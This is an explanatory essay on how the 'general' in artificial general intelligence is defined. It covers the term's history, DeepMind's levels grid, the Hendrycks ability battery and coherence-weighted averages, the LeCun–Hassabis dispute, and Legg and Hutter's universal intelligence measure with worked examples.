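# What "general" means in artificial general intelligence: human-level performance, any kind of input, causal models and fast learning

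## What is artificial general intelligence, and why is "general" disputed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general abilities, rather than one that can do only a few tasks. A chess program plays chess and a spam filter sorts mail, while an AGI could do both, along with most of the other mental work that people do. The term dates from the 1990s, and several of the largest AI companies now say they aim to build one, but the field has never agreed on a definition. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out.

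*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three well-known proposals for defining artificial general intelligence. One grades performance on tasks, one scores a battery of tests adapted from human psychology, and one measures how efficiently a system learns. These are different quantities, so a system can do well on one and badly on another, and better evidence about what AI systems can do would not settle the dispute by itself. "Intelligence" is already hard to define (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy definitions), and "general" adds a further difficulty because people disagree about what a system has to be general over.

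### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that automated factories and armies would make arms races unstable, and wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" as the software that might run them. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud did not require them to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

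The phrase caught on only after Shane Legg reinvented it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial to keep. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates this to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used a rival term, "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed unfair to good chess programs, and partly because philosophers used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name also recalled the "g factor" in psychology, a common ability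 thought to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the book's subject as research "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". They contrasted this with what people came to call narrow AI, meaning programs that do one thing, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had lost sight of its original aim, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else.

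Gubrud defined AGI by the jobs a machine could do. Goertzel and Pennachin also considered what it could learn to do later. In their 2007 book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, AGI systems have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and are able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them.

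AGI was still a slightly disreputable topic in 2010, when Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, Hassabis gave a talk that August on approaches to building AGI and hesitated before saying the term. The embarrassment faded, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later wrote AGI into its charter, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is similar to Gubrud's but is framed around the economy rather than the military.

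### Breadth and level

The term "AGI" tends to combine two things that can vary separately: how many kinds of task a system can handle (its breadth, or generality) and how well it does each one (its level). The science journalist George Musser gives two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, so its level is superhuman, but it is extremely narrow. The first large language models, programs that produce text, were broad but weak, since they would attempt a recipe, a poem or a piece of computer code on request but could barely hold a paragraph together.

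Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a grading scheme on this distinction in 2023, under the title "Levels of AGI". As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them, performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches some target level. The second definition depends on the first. Write p(t) for how well a system does on task t, and θ for the level that counts as good enough. The system's breadth is then the set of tasks for which

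p(t) ≥ θ,

and raising θ can only shrink that set. For the calculator, the set contains arithmetic however high θ goes and never contains anything else. For an early language model it is very wide when θ is low and almost empty when θ is the standard of a skilled professional. So to call a system "general" is to leave something out until one adds a level.

The DeepMind scheme ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with people. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought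 this two-way split too coarse in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), proposed five grades of breadth. The highest covers every human cognitive task in every domain.

Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean something far above human level, which researchers usually call superintelligence. Goertzel, who expected machines to pass the human level eventually, told Musser that that level was "an arbitrary point".

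### How developers build and test today's models

Most of the current argument is about large language models and the systems that companies build around them. Developers make these models in stages. The first is pretraining. The developers gather an enormous body of text, nowadays usually with images and sound as well, cut it into short pieces (tokens), and have a neural network guess each token from the ones before it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. For each guess it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then computes a penalty:

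penalty = −log p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The procedure nudges the weights in whichever direction would have lowered the penalty, and does this over and over across the whole body of text.

Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that guessing the next word, which looks like a task as narrow as chess, is a special case because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Completing "The capital of Mongolia is" requires geography, completing "17 × 6 =" requires arithmetic, and knowledge of any other subject people write about can also help.

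After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet very useful for answering questions. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human judges prefer, and rewarding correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The weights usually stay fixed after that. The model can still use information in the current conversation, but it loses that information when the conversation ends unless other software has saved it.

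That other software is part of the harness, the program around a model that controls what information the model receives, what it can store and which tools it can use. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. AGI Society reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues compare judging a model with its tools to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use and because the model is getting harder to separate from the rest.

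ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another or with humans. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists some that researchers have commonly given to language models, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). A score on any of these can mislead if the questions and answers were in the pretraining data, because the model may be repeating what it has seen. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test questions that developers have kept private. They also want to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education and do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

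### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

Even when the test questions are kept private, a score doesn't show how quickly someone learned the skill. Suppose two people get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, but one grew up in Lisbon and the other started from nothing six months ago. The exam has measured their Portuguese correctly, but their marks are little help in predicting which of them would learn Finnish faster.

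This gap is wider for machines, because a programmer can write a skill into a machine without the machine learning anything. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, treats the ability to learn as a condition of intelligence and concludes that a calculator has none, however good it is at sums. Xu also says that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but not when tested afterwards. Language models are hard to classify this way, because they can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation without any change to their weights.

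"General" therefore has two common senses, which Xu records. A general system can be one that solves a wide range of problems, or one that solves problems its developers did not foresee. A system might achieve the first with a very large set of skills, but the second requires it to handle problems those skills don't cover. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, similarly divide published definitions of AGI into those about what a system can already do and those about what it can learn to do. They also sort the definitions by scope, from anything at all, through anything important or anything humans can do, to only the important things humans can do. The phrase "human-level" does not settle which kind a definition is because, as Aguilera Briones notes, two definitions can both use it while one measures output and the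 other measures learning.

### Four answers

The dispute over "general" comes down largely to four proposals about what an AGI must have.

- The human-level definition counts a system as AGI if it performs as well as a human across a wide range of tasks, however it does so. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a version in which the system must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

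- Another proposal is that a general system can take in any kind of input (any modality, in the jargon), whether text, images, sound or touch. Some people would add a body that can move and handle things, though IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists that among the points still in dispute.

- A general system, on the causal proposal, has a model of the data-generating process, meaning the mechanism in the world that produces the data it observes. Someone with a causal model of the weather knows that a falling barometer goes with a coming storm, and also that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain.

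- The remaining proposal is that a general system uses what it already knows to learn new tasks quickly, from little experience. Its best-known form is François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills.

People sometimes offer the last three proposals as replacements for the human-level definition and sometimes as extra conditions on top of it. Xu's own definition allows for extra conditions. Its core is adapting to an open-ended environment with limited computing resources, and researchers disagree about which further principles to add. Some add causal inference or continuous learning from new experience. Morris and colleagues in effect add none, since their levels concern only what a system does and not how it does it.

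Whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on whether fast learning replaces human-level performance as the definition or is added to it as a further condition. A machine that can master any new job within a week but has so far learned only two would be an AGI under the first definition. It would not yet be one under the second, because it cannot perform at human level across a wide range of tasks. A machine that already does everything an office worker does but can never learn anything more would fail both definitions, and would qualify only if human-level performance were enough by itself.

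## Is performing as well as a human enough?

Most people who talk about AGI have the human-level definition in mind, and there is a good case for it. A machine that could do any office job as well as the person who has it now would change the economy in much the same way however it worked inside. Employers would probably not care if it learned slowly or lacked an inner model of the world, unless its work suffered.

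Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, give six principles for defining AGI, the first of which is to focus on "capabilities, not processes". They point out that researchers have no agreed way of telling whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness would be useless in practice. Requiring a machine to work like a brain would also have been a mistake, because the networks behind modern language models succeeded with only loose inspiration from the brain and without learning the way people do. The principle isn't meant to be permanent, since research into how networks work internally may one day yield good measures of process too.

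The human-level definition also makes it easy to show that a system is not an AGI at some level. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system is an AGI is harder, because nobody can list every task. Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system that passed nearly all of them, including the new ones, would count as general for practical purposes, and any tasks it still failed would probably be too unusual to matter.

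### Jobs as the yardstick

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. An AI program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American employment database, including paralegal, dishwasher, computer programmer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people already do all of these jobs.

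At least eight of the 22 jobs are clearly manual, so software without a body could score at most about 64% on this sample. For that reason, most later versions of the human-level definition exclude physical work or make it optional.

*What is AGI?* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that Nilsson later softened the test. Machines would only have to be able to do the jobs, not actually have taken them. One reason was that some jobs disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested fixing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driving licence.

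The post raises the obvious objection that no single human could pass all those exams. It answers that many unusually able people could pass nearly any of them if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself much faster. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the test from which jobs a system can do to which jobs it could learn.

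OpenAI's 2018 charter also focuses on work, but requires AGI to outperform humans rather than match them. Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores mechanism and offers economic value as a yardstick. But they object that some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price, although part of their value may show up indirectly in book sales or in the careers of good managers. They also object that a system has economic value only once someone uses it. A law could keep a capable machine out of hospitals, and it would be strange to say that the law had made it less intelligent. Another of their principles is therefore to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

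It is also unclear whether "work" in the charter includes manual work. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not.

Profit is an even worse guide to general intelligence than other monetary measures. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has brought in billions but is not generally intelligent.

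### The grid of levels

Morris and colleagues filled in their own grid of performance levels in September 2023, roughly as follows.

| Level | Compared with skilled adults | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging | about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
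| Competent | 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none yet |

A system earns a general rating at a given level if it reaches that level on *most* cognitive tasks, though it can be much better on a few. The chatbots of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging" because they were weaker at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people have meant by AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits better at "Virtuoso", two levels higher, so two people who both say they use a human-level definition may mean quite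 different levels of ability.

The general column covers non-physical tasks, including what the paper calls metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A human-level definition can therefore take learning into account by treating it as one more task that people do. A machine that could never learn anything new would fail that task, but it is less clear whether failing should disqualify it. Morris and colleagues call such abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, yet they list as an open question whether a system must always have them to reach a given level.

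They leave other questions open, including which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system has to pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though each person is better at some tasks than others. Until someone settles these questions, the grid is more useful for organising judgements about AI systems than for measuring the systems.

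### Testing abilities instead of tasks

One way to avoid testing an endless list of tasks is to test a few underlying abilities, on the theory that a system with all of them could do most of the tasks. In Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues do this by dividing human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

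Under the framework, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, and work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentiles, which the framework doesn't combine into one number. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

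The framework is still a plan. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show describe imaginary systems, because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public. They also admit that the link between faculties and real work still needs evidence. A system that can't plan would probably do badly at long projects, but nobody has shown how much planning ability a given job needs.

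Hendrycks and colleagues had already gone further in October 2025 by scoring actual models. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many different mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on another, the two probably use a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three tiers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Most major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow it to some degree.

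Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from this theory, give each 10 points, and divide those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a hidden rule), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adapting to a rule that changes without warning. Each narrow ability comes with sample questions. Graders use the best tests available at the time to decide whether a system can do that kind of task, then add up the points. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

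| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
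| Long-term memory storage | recalling a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | following a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a talk, judging which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reaction times, copying text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

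GPT-5 got full marks for the two abilities closest to schoolwork, mathematics and literacy, and lost only one point on general knowledge. It scored 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. It could produce ideas and words fluently but got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up statements presented as fact. Vision and hearing accounted for 10 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, so the size of the improvement depends partly on whether a general system has to see and hear.

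Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for any model released in 2026. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to current systems, at least on reasoning. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) recorded in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-5 had scored at most 18%. The battery includes this kind of abstract reasoning, but the other abilities may not have improved as quickly. Long-term memory matters most for the total because it had the most points left to gain.

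### Can strength in one ability make up for a gap in another?

The 57% is an ordinary average. Out of 10, GPT-5's scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, so the arithmetic mean is

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 57 / 10 = 5.7,

or 57%. An average of this kind treats abilities as interchangeable. A point lost on memory does no harm if the system gains one on mathematics, even though a person who forgets every conversation can't put that right by getting better at calculus.

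The geometric mean makes the opposite assumption. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. This looks too harsh, and it also gives too much credit to a barely working skill. If GPT-5 had scored 1 instead of 0 on long-term memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49%.

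Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise by using a whole family of averages, the generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

The s's are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strong score can make up for a weak one. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. For a system with two abilities, scoring 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

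Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The average is high only if a system does well under both lenient and strict assumptions, which requires its abilities to be fairly even.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, but this makes little difference. The 16% at p = 0 is more of a problem, because the exact geometric mean is zero. The calculation gives 16% only because it replaces any zero with an arbitrary tiny positive number, so that the formula still works. Making that number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% to about 8%, although GPT-5 would be no worse at anything. The final 24% is less sensitive to this choice, since it averages over many values of p, but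 the choice still affects it.

Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that 24% is closer to the truth than 58%. This evidence is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales, and can easily be close by accident. The later result for GPT-5.5 makes the comparison look worse. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would average 90%, but would get only about 38% by Fourati's formula. So if GPT-5.5 still had no long-term memory, its coherence score could not be above 38%, however many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it solved. The puzzles measure reasoning, and a model can improve greatly at reasoning while its abilities remain uneven.

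The general worry behind the coherence measure is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely share it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Their definition of AGI also avoids the averaging problem because it requires a score of 100%, which every one of these averages reaches only when all ten abilities do. The choice of average therefore affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies.

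A language model with no lasting memory can compensate by keeping a huge amount of text in its current input, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. But a person with a bad memory who keeps careful notes may do a job perfectly well, and someone who judges capabilities rather than processes has no obvious reason to rate that person lower for using notes.

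The stronger part of the argument against contortions is that they fail at some tasks. Holding everything in the current input takes a lot of computation, can overwhelm the model's attention, and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, stops working for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, longer tests would expose the gap without anyone needing to ask how the memory works. If an AI with a good filing system passed even those tests, a supporter of the human-level definition should give it the points.

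Requiring even performance across abilities can also go too far. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's ten scores using geometric means of the narrow abilities within each one. On-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each narrow ability counts equally. Auditory processing drops from 60% to nearly zero because GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and the sounds within words. By that standard, a tone-deaf person with otherwise perfect hearing would have almost no auditory ability. A sensible rule would let strength in one narrow skill partly make up for weakness in another, but would allow much less of this among the broad abilities that most work depends on. An averaging formula can't determine where to draw that line, because it depends on what work requires.

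### Compared with whom, on what tasks, and with what resources?

Aguilera Briones notes that the phrase "as good as a human" leaves out which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions.

Whether a system performs as well as a human can depend on which humans it is compared with. DeepMind's 2023 scheme uses people who have the relevant skill, so it compares a system's English writing only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. The company's 2026 framework uses educated adults in general, whatever their skills. Suppose that one in fifty of those adults can write a computer program. A system that programs only as well as the worst of these programmers would outperform 98% of the comparison group under the 2026 framework, but would rank at the bottom under the 2023 scheme.

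Hendrycks and colleagues use a different standard, the "well-educated adult." They say a perfect score represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, not just anyone with a degree, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with actual people.

A definition can avoid this problem by specifying its comparison group, but this produces several definitions where there seemed to be one. Someone asking whether a machine has ordinary human mental abilities would naturally compare it with the general population, while someone asking whether it could replace skilled workers would compare it with those workers.

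Deciding which tasks to include is harder, because people are bad at guessing which ones need general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 several leading AI scientists thought a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs went on to beat the best players but could do nothing else. MIRI adds that a 1960s researcher might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google built its cars with shortcuts the researcher might not have imagined, including very precise maps of almost every road in the country.

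Tests of human ability have a related weakness. In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that their designers built them to tell people apart and assumed that everyone taking them would share the basic features of human intelligence. Another contribution to the volume argues that human tests can't directly measure AI abilities, although parts of them can be reused in new tests. When a person reorders a list of numbers well, a psychologist can infer something about their memory in daily life, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. That may not be true of GPT-5, which got full marks for textual working memory and none for remembering anything from the previous week, a combination that would be very strange in an educated adult.

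This is a serious objection to reading the battery as an IQ test for machines. It is less serious if the battery is a list of things people can do, since a system that can't remember what happened last week has a real gap whatever the correlations are. But then a high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because a zero shows that something is missing. Full marks on the sample questions show that a system can do tasks of that kind, but may not show much about how it would do in jobs where the same ability matters in a person.

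Job tests don't have this weakness, because they measure the work itself. But there are thousands of jobs, and each takes a long time to test. Short ability tests are quicker but measure job performance only indirectly, so it would make sense to use both. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for any system about to be deployed.

The choice of tasks affects the score even within a single battery. Without mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, GPT-5's average on the remaining seven abilities would be 40% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Vaguer standards are even easier to meet, such as outperforming a well-educated adult on "many cognitive tasks". Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they meet this standard against several kinds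 of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance could support it. The ability battery could not, even though the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from there, because a system can be better than a person at many things and still be very bad at others.

The time and other resources a system uses also matter. A self-driving car that recognises a hazard a minute too late is no use, and an assistant that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth much more than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to report it for every faculty. Both choices are defensible. Under a definition that ignored speed and other resources altogether, a machine could qualify even if it took a year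 to write each email or looked up every answer in an impossibly large table.

Giving the humans and the machine the same tools is fair, but it can undermine the test. If both can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures memory for history. Testing humans without tools is not always best either. Morris and colleagues point out that the useful comparison for a self-driving car may be a person driving a modern car with driver-assistance features, since that is what the machine would replace.

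The last difficulty is cost. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of AI replacing every hairdresser in the world by offering slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. If this doesn't count as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without human-level AI ever existing. If it does count, then any product that buyers prefer to human work might qualify, and many ordinary machines already meet that standard. One way to keep the human-level definition is to judge only quality, so that the machine doesn't qualify because its haircuts are worse. But people could then lose their jobs before AI counts as human-level, which is a problem for anyone using the definition to predict job losses.

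## Is human intelligence itself general?

Every definition that uses people as the standard of generality assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption on the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than computers because they can't search through enough possible moves or hold them in memory.

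Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that LeCun had made a similar point at a conference in Paris, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him from the podcast as saying that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems they can't imagine. The magazine also reports the usual reply, that people are generalists at least compared with calculators.

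Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models are both approximately general in this sense, and compared them to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

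In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine in principle, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Chess is a weak example for LeCun's side because it shows how well people do one task, not how many tasks they can learn. Someone who has learned chess, law and plumbing has broad abilities even if a machine does each of them better. But Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines is also weak. An ordinary laptop with enough extra memory could run any program, including one that learns by trying every possible solution, and nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent. With unlimited time and memory, almost any computer would count as general, so the useful question is how much a system can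 do with limited amounts of both.

### A definition without humans

Universal intelligence, the idea that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence, has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. They began with an informal definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned each part of it into mathematics:

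Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent. It is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far, and it could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after the agent acts.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1.
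- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the "reference machine", which is in effect the programming language.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If the task on an intelligence test is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.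 People who answer 10 are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the simpler rule is more likely.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess, and chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. The learner would play chess very badly, but it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

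Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but they describe the brain as "quite specialised" because so much of it processes information from the human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might score about as well as people or better. So LeCun's claim has some support from Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

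This would be hard to find out, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter propose testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

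### The choice of machine

Even an exact calculation of Υ would depend on the reference machine. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two environments, a coin game whose shortest program is 2 bits long and a maze whose shortest program is 5 bits long. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. Agent A scores 1 in the coin game and 0 in the maze, while agent B scores 0.5 in the coin game and 1 in the maze:

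Υ(A) = 0.25 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.25

Υ(B) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1 ≈ 0.156.

A is more intelligent. Now take a different reference machine, whose language happens to have a short command for mazes and needs a longer program for the coin game, so that the two complexities swap:

Υ(A) = 0.03125 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.031

Υ(B) = 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.266.

B now wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

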